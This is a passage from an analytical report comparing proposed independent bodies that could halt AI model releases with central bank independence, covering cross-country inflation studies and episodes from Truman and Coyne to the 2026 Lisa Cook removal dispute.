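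A narrower goal would be easier to monitor. For financial stability, Tucker suggests that politicians approve a target level of resilience, and Money and Banking mentions a limit on the expected frequency of crises like that of 2008. An AI equivalent might be a ceiling on how much a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, measured by tests that outsiders can repeat. The companies' own safety thresholds come closest to this. But OpenAI's committee may order a halt even when a model meets them, so outsiders cannot use them to judge whether a halt was right. This discretion also protects the public when management has set the thresholds too loosely.

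Management can also change the company's safety standards. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic largely removed from its safety policy a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A guardian who relies on the company's standard therefore has a measurable goal only while the company keeps that standard.

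Investors accepted the mission when they bought shares, but no legislature debated it. That matters less if the guardian only acts to prevent mass deaths, because the wish to avoid them is at least as settled as the wish for stable prices. People disagree much more about how AI should affect jobs, privacy or war. A guardian that blocked a model because it would put too many people out of work would be making the kind of distributive choice that Tucker reserves for politicians.

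Even a narrow safety decision benefits some staff, investors, customers and rivals and harms others. By the standard Tucker applies to interest rates, these gains and losses can count as side effects if the guardian is pursuing a limited aim that others set. They look more like the guardian's own policy if it also chose the aim.

The commitment condition gives guardians their best argument. Managers who promise caution are tempted to break their word, like the government on the flood plain, and published advice would do little to stop them, since they could release the model anyway. But if a rival releases something equally dangerous a month later, a halt gains the public just that month, which is valuable only if defenders use it to prepare.

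Tucker's reliance on esteem also works badly when decisions are secret. Just Security notes that the decisions of OpenAI's committee are not public. A member who stopped a release might anger colleagues whose shares had lost value, while outsiders who would have admired her would never hear about it. Outside experts could not check her reasoning either. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse them, but a body can publish its decisions and its general reasons without those details.

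It is also unclear who the guardian's principal is, meaning the person or group it acts for and answers to. In Tucker's scheme, an agency answers to the legislature for how it does its job, and the legislature answers to voters for having created it. A guardian cannot take instructions from shareholders, because it exists to resist their pressure, and "humanity" cannot give instructions or dismiss anyone. For OpenAI, the state attorneys general to whom it made commitments come closest to being a principal, but each represents the people of only one state, and the risk is worldwide.

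The lack of a principal matters most when the guardian orders a halt by mistake. The guardian can reverse itself, but the people who made the error may be the last to notice it. They may also share an outlook, as Riles's central bankers do. Trustees who take most of their advice from safety researchers could overrate a danger, just as people with friends in finance underrate one. An override by Anthropic's stockholders would not show that the trustees had been wrong, since the stockholders have a financial stake in a release.

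A defender could reply that a guardian can lift a mistaken halt at its next meeting, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This justifies leaning towards caution, but only up to a point, because patients may die waiting for a treatment, and a less careful rival may take a permanent lead over the halted company. A charter could make mistakes easier to correct by having each halt lapse after 90 days unless the guardian renews it and publishes its reasons. It could also let an outside panel with no stake in the company hear appeals. Both rules are in the spirit of Tucker's demand for open overrides, and neither leaves the final decision to people who profit from release.

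Tucker distinguishes bodies that could meet his conditions after reform from bodies that never could. A guardian with a narrow, published safety standard and an outside appeals process belongs largely in the first group, though a legislature would still need to approve its goal. A guardian that decides for itself what benefits humanity belongs in the second, however able and selfless its members are.

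### Who is being overruled

Tucker's conditions are strict because an insulated agency takes power away from elected politicians. A guardian usually takes it from a chief executive, who is also unelected. When Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). So a defender of guardians can argue that they take no power from voters. Releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, while withholding one mostly leaves their situation unchanged. On this view, releasing a model needs more justification than waiting.

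Critics who see guardians as self-appointed rulers have a stronger case when the customer is the state. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the defence official Emil Michael accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the US military personally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the government should determine lawful military use. Both men were criticising a company's management, but a trust that enforced those limits would be open to the same criticism.

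Tech Policy Press describes the dispute as closer to an ordinary procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. That is a good answer while the military can buy a similar model elsewhere, but it weakens as fewer firms can supply one, because a refusal to sell then starts to work like a veto on policy.

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that AI is becoming the lens through which citizens read, deliberate and decide, and that a small number of private firms are writing its rules without them. Moving a decision from an executive to a trustee does not address this objection, because citizens still have no say in it.

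This leads to the view that only public law can make such power legitimate. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, conclude from the Pentagon dispute that democratic structures need renovating, and warn against treating one AI company as more ethical than another. Amodei himself told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions, and called for regulation. Tucker's reasoning also supports this view, because only a legislature can turn a private mission into a public one.

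Public power can be arbitrary too. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) recounts how the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off access entirely. By the company's account, the order did not detail the security concern behind it. An official who acts without published standards has a democratic chain of command, but he fails several of Tucker's conditions as plainly as any trustee does.

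Wilf-Townsend thinks the Supreme Court has ruled out an independent federal regulator, which would once have been the obvious compromise, by letting the president fire the heads of independent agencies at will. The Court decided this by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, as Mukunda (2026) notes in *AI has no future without credible regulation*. Americans who want insulation from both the companies and the president therefore have to look for it elsewhere.

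### Insulation inside the laboratory and outside it

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes copying the protections of independent agencies inside AI companies. He starts with OpenAI, whose board at the time was supposed to check the chief executive but relied on people he controlled to tell it about dangerous models. This information came from a Preparedness Team and a Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive chose the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. If the team found a risk and the group dismissed it, the group could recommend doing nothing.

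Caputo would protect members of both bodies from removal, require the board to ratify their appointments, and have the members report directly to the board. He would also pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. A safety researcher could then bring bad news to the board without risking her job. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and use money that could go into useful products.

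These changes would make a guardian better informed, which any halt requires. They would not give it a clearer goal or a principal, and they would help little if the board sided with management. Caputo thinks democratic oversight is the better way to protect the public and regards these changes as a supplement to it.

Formal protection also cannot remove the influence of whoever chooses the members. Resnick argues in *The Independence Illusion* that company directors who pass every legal test of independence still belong to the social circle of the managers they monitor, and usually needed management's approval to get their seats. Riles makes the same point about central bankers. Trustees who choose their own successors depend less on management, but they may keep choosing people who think as they do.

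The Just Security article, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, proposes giving the decision to an external body with binding authority, whose members the company does not select. Nominations would be open and worldwide, and an industry-wide fund could replace dependence on a single firm. The body would also act before harm spreads, since reviewing individual cases afterwards would be too slow for AI. This plan deals with capture by one company much better than Caputo's does. However, it describes the body as answerable "only to the public interest", which, like answerability to humanity, doesn't identify anyone who could dismiss a failing member.

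Wilf-Townsend would keep a public agency in charge and put independent auditors between it and the companies. The auditors could hold long licences that officials could end only through a formal process. They could also pay more than the civil service does for scarce technical staff. The president would still control the agency but would have less direct control over day-to-day testing.

Auditors can favor the firms they inspect. Wilf-Townsend cites a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that auditors systematically under-reported pollution when factories chose and paid them. When the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common pool and better monitored, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Auditing an AI system is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions, but the same changes to selection and pay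 would remove an obvious reason for auditors to favor their clients.

Some states have begun to require or support outside review by law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for state-approved organisations that verify AI systems. Such laws give outside checkers the approval of an elected legislature, which a company charter cannot do, but the power to audit is much weaker than the power to stop a release.

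## Cross-country statistics on central bank independence

Most proposals for protecting a safety body would change its written rules. Economists can test how much such rules matter for central banks, because nearly every country has one, the laws differ, and inflation is easy to compare. In rich countries, strong legal protection for the central bank has usually gone with low inflation. The link has been much less reliable in other countries, and economists still disagree about whether the laws cause the low inflation.

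### Turning a law into a number

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, assessed the central bank laws in force in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored 16 legal features from 0 to 1. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.5, and a term of under four years scores 0. If the executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally, the bank scores 0 on dismissal.

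The marks combine into one score. Rules about the governor's appointment, term and dismissal count for 20%. Who makes policy and who wins a dispute with the government together count for 15%, and the priority the law gives to stable prices counts for another 15%. The remaining half depends on how strictly the law limits the bank's lending to the government, since a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money.

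The item on stable prices measures how narrow the bank's task is rather than how well the bank is insulated. A bank that could choose its own aims would score lower on this item. A high overall score therefore means that a bank is well protected and has a strict mandate.

In the 1980s the typical rich country and the typical developing country had almost the same score for legal independence, 0.33 and 0.34. But a questionnaire that Cukierman and colleagues sent to specialists showed that central banks in developing countries were much less independent in practice. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed, and governors lasted about 13 months on average.

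The researchers therefore also counted how often governors changed. They expected a central bank to be much less independent if its governor changed more than about once every four or five years, because a governor who leaves before the next election has little reason to plan beyond it. Frequent vacancies also let the government pick people who will do what it wants. Low turnover is harder to interpret, since an obedient governor may stay for decades.

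The table gives their figures for five countries in the 1980s, with inflation converted from logarithms to ordinary annual rates.

| Country | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | about 320% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0 | 38% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3% |

### Lower inflation, mostly in rich countries

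Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The study's inflation averages cover 1955–1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

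This made independence appear to have almost no drawbacks, but averages over three decades can hide the harm done by bringing inflation down in a particular year. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen 1995) cites several studies, including Debelle and Fischer's, in which reducing inflation led to at least as many job losses, and apparently more, where the central bank was more independent.

Cukierman and colleagues also found that a higher legal score went with lower inflation among industrial countries. They estimated that a country with West Germany's score would have inflation about 3 percentage points lower than one with Japan's. Japan's actual inflation was much lower than its score predicted, and they point to its finance ministry, which was unusually hostile to inflation and strongly influenced the central bank.

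The limits on lending to the government explain nearly all of this result. Rules about the governor's job, the bank's objectives and who makes policy added nothing significant. The limits prohibit specific actions, while most of the other rules only affect who decides and under what pressure.

In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors did. For a country with 11% inflation and a new governor every ten years, the estimates imply that a new governor every two years would be associated with inflation of about 27%. This could be partly because governments sack governors when inflation is high. In data by decade, high turnover predicted later inflation and high inflation predicted later turnover, which the researchers call a vicious circle.

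Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, analysed 59 studies together. They found significant publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. After allowing for this bias, they still found that independence affects inflation. Another version of the paper reports that the result for OECD countries is sensitive to the choice of index and years.

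More recent datasets cover many more countries. *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (Romelli, 2024) describes an index for 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 that also scores banks' control over their own finances and what they must disclose. Romelli's *Trends in central bank independence* counts 370 reforms and finds that the trend towards legal independence continued after both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023.

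Recent studies still disagree about what central bank independence achieves. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) find that it lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Unlike most earlier researchers, they also find a larger long-run effect in developing countries. If they are right, earlier studies may have measured the effects of independence laws too soon.

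On the other side, Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies during the calm decades before the 2008 crisis. The general quality of a country's institutions was associated with better results, while central bank independence had no significant effect. These countries may have become too alike for the comparison to show much, since it is hard to estimate what would happen without an independent central bank if almost every rich country has one.

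### The people who defend the law

A correlation between independence and low inflation could have several causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that a desire for economic stability may lead countries to create independent central banks. Posen made the most developed argument of this kind. He started from McCallum's objection that a government tempted to inflate can also take back the power it delegated to the central bank. A law alone cannot protect an independent bank, which also needs a group that will fight for it when its decisions hurt.

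He thought banks and other financial firms were best placed to do this. Unexpected inflation hurts them, and they advise governments, watch the central bank closely and supply candidates to run it. He argued that a country where these firms are united and have political influence will have an independent central bank and low inflation. Without such firms, copying another country's law is unlikely to keep inflation down for long.

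Posen couldn't observe lobbying across countries, so he built an index from four features that should make it effective:

- **Banks that combine several businesses**, such as lending and selling securities, because they should agree more easily on what they want from monetary policy.
- **A separate bank supervisor**, because banks under the central bank's own supervision have a reason to try to weaken it.
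- **A federal state**, because groups organised across the whole country have an advantage in national policy there.
- **A legislature with few parties**, because a fragmented one gives more influence to local interests.

He tested the index on 17 OECD countries, using averages for each decade from 1950 to 1989. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between observations) in financial opposition to inflation was associated with a legal score 0.10 higher and inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he controlled for this opposition, the legal score no longer helped to predict inflation. He found the same pattern, though weaker, in 32 countries, 15 of them developing.

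Posen's argument also explains why legal independence might fail where inflation is very high. Banks there have learned to live with inflation, as Brazil's did by investing heavily in automation, and may even profit from it. They would therefore have little reason to defend a central bank that tried to bring inflation down.

But federalism and the structure of banking could affect inflation for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Belgium only partly fits his theory. In the 1980s it had the highest score for financial opposition to inflation and one of the lowest scores for legal central bank independence among industrial countries (0.17), yet average inflation was only about 5%. This fits the claim that powerful opponents of inflation keep it low, but they evidently didn't need an independent central bank to do it.

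Campillo and Miron (1997) challenged both explanations in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, which studied inflation from 1973 to 1994 in up to 62 countries. In their estimate for 18 rich countries, having West Germany's legal score rather than Japan's was associated with inflation about 3.8 points lower when no other factors were included. When they added factors such as past inflation, political instability, trade and government debt, the difference shrank to about 1.8 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

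Other factors explained inflation better. In the full sample, inflation was higher in countries that imported less relative to the size of their economies and in those that began the period with more public debt. Campillo and Miron concluded that financial opposition explained little of the variation in inflation between countries.

Their test can easily miss a real effect of central bank laws on inflation, because it uses nine explanatory factors for only 18 countries. One of those factors is inflation from 1948 to 1972. Central bank laws change slowly, so a law may already have kept inflation low in those years. If it had, this control would remove part of the law's effect.

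Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger reviewed the challenges to these findings in *An Update of Theory and Evidence* and concluded that the link between independence and lower inflation is "quite robust". Their conclusion answers the charge that the correlation is a statistical accident, but does not by itself refute Posen, who agreed that the correlation was real and disputed its cause.

### Ways round a reform

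Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, looked at what happened after countries gave their central banks more independence. Inflation fell in countries where political institutions placed moderate limits on those in power. Reform had little to correct where strong limits already left politicians less scope for harmful policies, and politicians could ignore the new law where the limits were very weak.

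Even when reform brought inflation down, it could push government spending up. Acemoglu and colleagues found signs of this "seesaw effect", apparently because politicians who could no longer please their supporters with easy money spent more instead.

Governments can also try to control who runs the bank. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2025) studied governors' biographies, press coverage and expert opinions, and found that appointments became more political from the 1980s onwards, particularly after reforms meant to insulate central banks. One plausible reason is that a government has more to gain from choosing the governor once it can no longer give the governor orders. Political appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results.

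### Measuring political pressure

Politicians can also put pressure on a central bank without changing its governing law or replacing its governor. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 for signs of such pressure, and recorded whether each bank reportedly resisted or gave in. In an average year, about 10% of the banks reportedly faced pressure. The true figure is probably higher, because the reports may miss cases where a governor gives in after a private phone call.

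*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* models what happens when a government threatens a public fight with its central bank. A populist government willing to accept serious harm from the fight will often win concessions from a bank that remains legally independent. As in Lohmann's model, the bank can give way before anyone formally overrules it.

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2026) estimates how such pressure affects the economy. Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules to collect more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials between 1933 and 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. But presidents may also contact the Fed for advice during a recession, so the number of contacts does not directly measure pressure.

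To separate the two, Drechsel used a statistical model of quarterly contacts, interest rates, prices, output and government finances. He looked for episodes in which contacts increased, interest rates fell and prices rose. He also assumed that political pressure was the main reason for the surge in contacts in late 1971, when Nixon wanted the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election.

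Ten additional contacts of this kind in one quarter lowered interest rates by about 1 percentage point and left prices about 4% higher after several years. Drechsel found little sign that output or employment rose. He calculated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over the following decade.

The method assumes that prices rise at first, so the evidence for lasting damage comes from prices after the first two quarters. The estimates are also uncertain. For the main result, the range Drechsel emphasises, which has a 68% probability of containing the true effect, is entirely above zero only at some points in time. The 7% figure is also based on counting every contact as pressure. But Drechsel found similarly strong effects on prices when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second known episode.

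Drechsel also found that political pressure raised people's expectations of inflation much more than an ordinary interest-rate cut did. When people see a president pressuring the central bank, they may conclude that it will tolerate more inflation in future. The bank then loses credibility even though its legal powers haven't changed.

### A guardian without a constituency

None of these studies can show what would happen if a country, or a company, copied the German central bank's law, because whatever leads a country to choose a strict law may also keep its inflation low. Still, a respectable legal score doesn't guarantee low inflation, as the case of Argentina shows, and a country can have low inflation without a high score, as Japan did.

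The same caution applies to the charter of a body that guards a company's mission. On the scale of Cukierman and colleagues, the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees under the 2023 design would score 0, while their power to choose their own successors would score close to 1. Neither score is good evidence of whether the trustees could keep a profitable model off the market. In rich countries, limits on central bank lending predicted inflation better than rules about appointments did. That is a weak reason, from a very different setting, to prefer a specific power to halt a release over a power to choose directors.

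Applying Posen's argument to a guardian means asking who would defend it after an expensive halt. Investors, staff and customers would see their losses straight away, while the public might not notice the halt's benefit. Safety-minded employees might support the guardian and have good access to management, but a halt could cut the value of their shares. Banks supervised by a central bank are in a somewhat similar position, since they gain from its independence in one way and lose in another.

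Insurers might be more reliable allies if they had to pay for accidents, and so might large customers who would face lawsuits over a dangerous product. State attorneys general could defend the commitments that OpenAI made to them. But allies have their own interests, as Riles found with central banks and finance. An insurer that covers only ordinary accidents would have little reason to support a halt meant to prevent a catastrophe.

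Some managers might respond to a strong guardian as governments have responded to strong central banks. If they could not release a model publicly, they might use it inside the company or offer it to selected customers under another name. They would also have more reason to try to influence who becomes a trustee. These responses are easier if the charter covers only public releases or leaves appointments open to management's influence.

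Outsiders could look for this kind of pressure by recording when trustees leave, as Cukierman and colleagues did with central bank governors. Several departures soon after disputes with management would be a warning sign. But trustees who stay for years may do so because their jobs are secure or because they have never opposed management.

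## Unpopular central bank decisions and what kept them in force

Five episodes, four from the United States and one from Canada, show more clearly than averages across many countries what happens in the weeks after an unpopular decision, when the people it hurts look for ways to reverse it. In each, a government wanted easier money than its central bank was inclined to give, and had some means of getting it. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in a May lecture at a Bank of Japan conference that legal protection is not enough in such conflicts, and that independence also depends on political support and on norms, such as not firing officials over policy disagreements.

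### The Fed stops propping up bonds, 1951

In 1942 the Fed agreed to help the Treasury pay for the war by holding down interest rates on government debt. It promised to keep the yield on long-term bonds at or below 2.5%, which meant buying bonds whenever too few private investors wanted them at that yield. The Fed paid with newly created money, so it could do little about inflation while the promise lasted.

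President Harry Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, wanted to keep the arrangement after the war. It kept the government's borrowing costs low, and Truman did not want families' war bonds to lose value. But inflation rose sharply after the Korean War began in June 1950, and by February 1951 consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of about 21%.

On January 31, 1951, Truman summoned the Fed's whole policy committee to the White House. The members avoided any clear commitment, but the White House announced that they had pledged to support bond prices. Marriner Eccles, a Fed governor, responded by giving reporters the Fed's confidential record of the meeting, which showed no such pledge. Truman had declined to reappoint Eccles as chair three years earlier, but Eccles had stayed on the board.

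The committee then told the Treasury that it would not keep supporting bonds on the old terms. Truman could have asked Congress to compel it by law, but Senator Paul Douglas, an economist from Truman's own party, was defending the Fed there. The Treasury also had a lot of debt to refinance and could not risk a long quarrel that frightened bondholders. Officials from the two sides negotiated a settlement, the Accord, and announced it on March 4. It left the Fed free to let long-term rates rise, and in exchange the Fed supported bond prices for a short transition.

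The Fed's chair, Thomas McCabe, resigned soon afterwards. Truman replaced him with William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated for the Treasury. But Martin, who stayed until 1970, raised rates in December 1965 over Lyndon Johnson's strong objections. The decision to stop buying bonds survived the change of chair partly because the Fed could carry it out alone. Once it stopped, yields would rise whether or not the Treasury agreed.

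### A governor removed and a rule written, 1961

James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada from 1955, kept money tight while unemployment rose to about 7% in 1960. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government wanted faster growth. Coyne also gave speeches on subjects well outside monetary policy, warning that Canada relied too heavily on foreign capital. Twenty-nine academic economists wrote to the finance minister, Donald Fleming, in December 1960 to call for a change in the Bank's management.

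The law didn't make clear who was responsible for monetary policy, and ministers had found this convenient. When people complained about high interest rates, ministers could tell Parliament that the Bank had set them. On May 30, 1961, seven months before Coyne's term ended, Fleming asked him to resign. Coyne refused and took the dispute to the newspapers.

The government had no power to dismiss Coyne over policy, so it introduced a bill declaring his office vacant. It also attacked the pension that the Bank's directors had granted him. Diefenbaker's large majority passed the bill in the House of Commons without letting Coyne testify. The opposition Liberals controlled the Senate, which heard him and rejected the bill. Coyne treated this as a vindication and resigned in July with his reputation intact. The government still got a new governor and a looser monetary policy.

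His successor, Louis Rasminsky, set out publicly how he thought the Bank and the government should settle future disputes. The Bank would run monetary policy in normal times. If the government seriously disagreed, it could instruct the Bank, and a governor who could not carry out the instruction in good conscience would resign. Parliament put a version of this into law in 1967. Before issuing a directive, the finance minister must consult the governor and get the cabinet's approval. The directive must be in writing, give specific terms and cover a set period, and the minister must publish it immediately.

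No government has ever issued a directive. The procedure works somewhat like the override cost in Lohmann's model, since a minister can always win but only by taking public responsibility for the result. It also protects the governor, because a minister who dislikes high interest rates but hasn't issued a directive has, in effect, accepted them and can no longer disclaim responsibility. But governors may sometimes have avoided a directive by giving way early.

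### Burns and Nixon, 1970 to 1972

Arthur Burns became chair of the Fed in February 1970, after years as an adviser to Richard Nixon. Nixon blamed tight money for his narrow defeat in the 1960 presidential election and wanted cheap credit before the 1972 election. He pressed Burns in private rather than trying to remove him, and the White House taping system recorded some of their conversations. In July 1971 Nixon's aides planted a false story that Burns wanted a large pay rise while urging wage restraint on everyone else. They also let it be known that Nixon might enlarge the Fed's board, which would have diluted Burns's influence.

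The overnight interest rate that the Fed steers fell from about 5.5% in August 1971 to about 3.3% the following February. Nixon won the 1972 election easily. Inflation rose from about 3% in 1972 to 11% in 1974.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Nixon. Burns thought that powerful unions and large firms caused much of the inflation, so he may have believed that the wage and price controls Nixon imposed in August 1971 made it safe to cut rates. The oil shock of late 1973 also raised prices. Drechsel's estimates cannot settle the matter, because they take the political pressure of late 1971 as given.

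In a 1979 lecture, Burns said that the Fed had had the power to stop the inflation early but had been caught up in the political and intellectual currents of the time. Whatever the causes, nobody had to override him, because he never made a firm decision to keep money tight before the election. Such a decision would have tested the Fed's independence in public.

### Volcker's disinflation, 1979 to 1982

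Paul Volcker worked under practically the same legal protections as Burns. President Jimmy Carter made him chair in August 1979, when inflation was nearly 12%. In October Volcker announced that the Fed would limit the growth of the money supply and let interest rates move in response. Kohn explains that Volcker thought this was necessary to reduce inflation, and that it freed policymakers from pretending to know which interest rate would achieve that. It presumably also helped politically, since the Fed never had to announce a 19% interest rate target.

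The overnight rate reached about that level in 1981, and rates on new mortgages rose above 18% that autumn. Unemployment peaked at 10.8% at the end of 1982. Builders mailed pieces of timber to the Fed, car dealers sent the keys of cars they couldn't sell, and farmers drove tractors to its headquarters. In December 1981 an armed man got into the building and threatened to take the board hostage.

Congress could have ended the policy, since the Fed's independence rests on an ordinary statute. Henry González, a Texas Democrat, threatened to impeach Volcker. In August 1982 the Democratic leader in the Senate, Robert Byrd, introduced a bill to force interest rates down. The bill did not pass, and President Ronald Reagan could have vetoed it if it had.

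Reagan's support was important but uneven. He mostly defended the Fed in public and gave Volcker a second term in 1983, but his officials often criticised it. A year later, according to Volcker's memoirs, Reagan's chief of staff told Volcker in Reagan's presence that the president was ordering him not to raise rates before the election. Volcker had not been planning to raise them, and he left without answering.

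Volcker also had public opinion partly on his side. By 1979 Americans commonly told pollsters that inflation was the country's most serious problem, so many accepted his aim even if they hated his methods. He explained the policy in speeches and press conferences and, as Kohn recalls, met the groups it hurt most. The meetings were often uncomfortable. Kohn thinks they showed that the Fed was listening, although nobody can tell how many opponents they won over.

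In 1982 Volcker moved back towards steering interest rates, and by the end of the year the overnight rate had fallen to about 9%. Kohn presents this as sensible flexibility, because inflation had come down, banks were under strain, and deregulation had weakened the link between the money supply and prices. These are good reasons, but Volcker eased while Congress was considering ways to force him to, so he may also have been conceding to avoid an override. He still kept the larger aim of controlling inflation, which was about 4% at the end of 1982 and did not return to its earlier highs.

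### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook, 2025 and 2026

The Fed kept its main interest rate at 4.25–4.5% until September 2025, while President Donald Trump demanded large cuts. Kohn notes that Trump justified his demands partly on budgetary grounds, so the cost of the public debt was part of the dispute, as it was in 1951.

In April 2025 Trump attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and an adviser said the administration was studying whether it could fire him. US shares, long-term government bonds and the dollar all fell, though investors were also worried about tariffs. Trump then said he had no intention of firing Powell.

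Trump had more success with appointments. He said he would appoint only Fed officials who supported lower borrowing costs (Fortune, 2025). When a governor left early in August 2025, he chose Stephen Miran, one of his own economic advisers, for the seat. Kohn describes appointments as the proper way for elected politicians to control a central bank over the medium and long term. But appointments can also become a slow way to override the bank if loyalty on interest rates becomes the main qualification.

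On August 25, 2025, Trump told Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor nominated by Joe Biden, that he was removing her over an accusation by Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency. According to AP's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026), Pulte alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook had described two homes as her primary residence, which can get a buyer a cheaper mortgage. Cook denies fraud and calls the accusation a pretext. Her lawyer says an earlier application to the same lender described one of the properties as a vacation home.

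Cook sued. A district court ordered that she stay in office during the case, and an appeals court left the order in place. Former officials, including all three living former Fed chairs, urged the Supreme Court to let her stay too. Axios' *Supreme Court says Fed governor Cook can remain in job pending arguments* (2025) quotes their warning that removing her would erode public confidence in the Fed.

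The pressure on Powell became a criminal matter in January 2026, when the Justice Department served the Fed with subpoenas over his testimony to Congress about an expensive renovation of its headquarters. Powell had mostly ignored Trump's insults, but this time he responded publicly. In a written and video statement that Bloomberg Government's *Fed Served With DOJ Subpoenas; Powell Vows to Stand Firm* (2026) describes as forceful, he blamed the threat of prosecution on the Fed's refusal to set interest rates to please the president. Kohn calls Powell's conduct "a master class in communication" because he stayed quiet for as long as possible, then rallied support by speaking out when the legal system was used against him.

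Some of that support came from Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, who said he would oppose any nominee to the Fed until the case was resolved. The Justice Department closed its investigation in April, and in May Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell as chair. But Kohn found the response in Congress troublingly limited, since many Republicans seemed reluctant to challenge the president directly.

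### What the Supreme Court decided

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled in two cases about the president's power to fire officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it upheld Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies for decades. In *Trump v. Cook* it voted five to four to let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit.

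The reasoning in *Cook* was partly procedural. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor and can keep her in office while they do so. A governor must also receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing, and Trump had given Cook neither.

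The Court went further and declared the Fed's protection constitutional, which the government had not disputed. The majority saw the Fed as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which had also been largely free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that a few paragraphs were not enough to decide such a question and that the result was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. An American AI regulator would have no comparable predecessor to cite.

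The majority did not define "cause". It rejected Cook's definition as too strict and the government's, which would have covered any concern about a governor's conduct or competence, as too loose. Whether misconduct qualified would depend partly on how serious it was and how closely it related to Cook's duties. It also remains unclear how far the Fed's protection extends beyond monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices left open how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors are protected, which could matter for its supervision of banks.

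Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a footnote that nothing forbade Trump from "trying again" with proper notice. In August the White House sent Cook a letter that largely repeated the old allegations, and in October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to consider them. Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose for their posts, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In November Cook refused to attend its hearing, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives December 14 as the hearing date.

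The ruling has therefore given Cook more time. She is still a governor more than 15 months after Trump said he was removing her. To remove her, he has to produce charges, consider her answer and defend the result in court. But the procedure doesn't specify who must judge the charges, so it may only delay a determined president.

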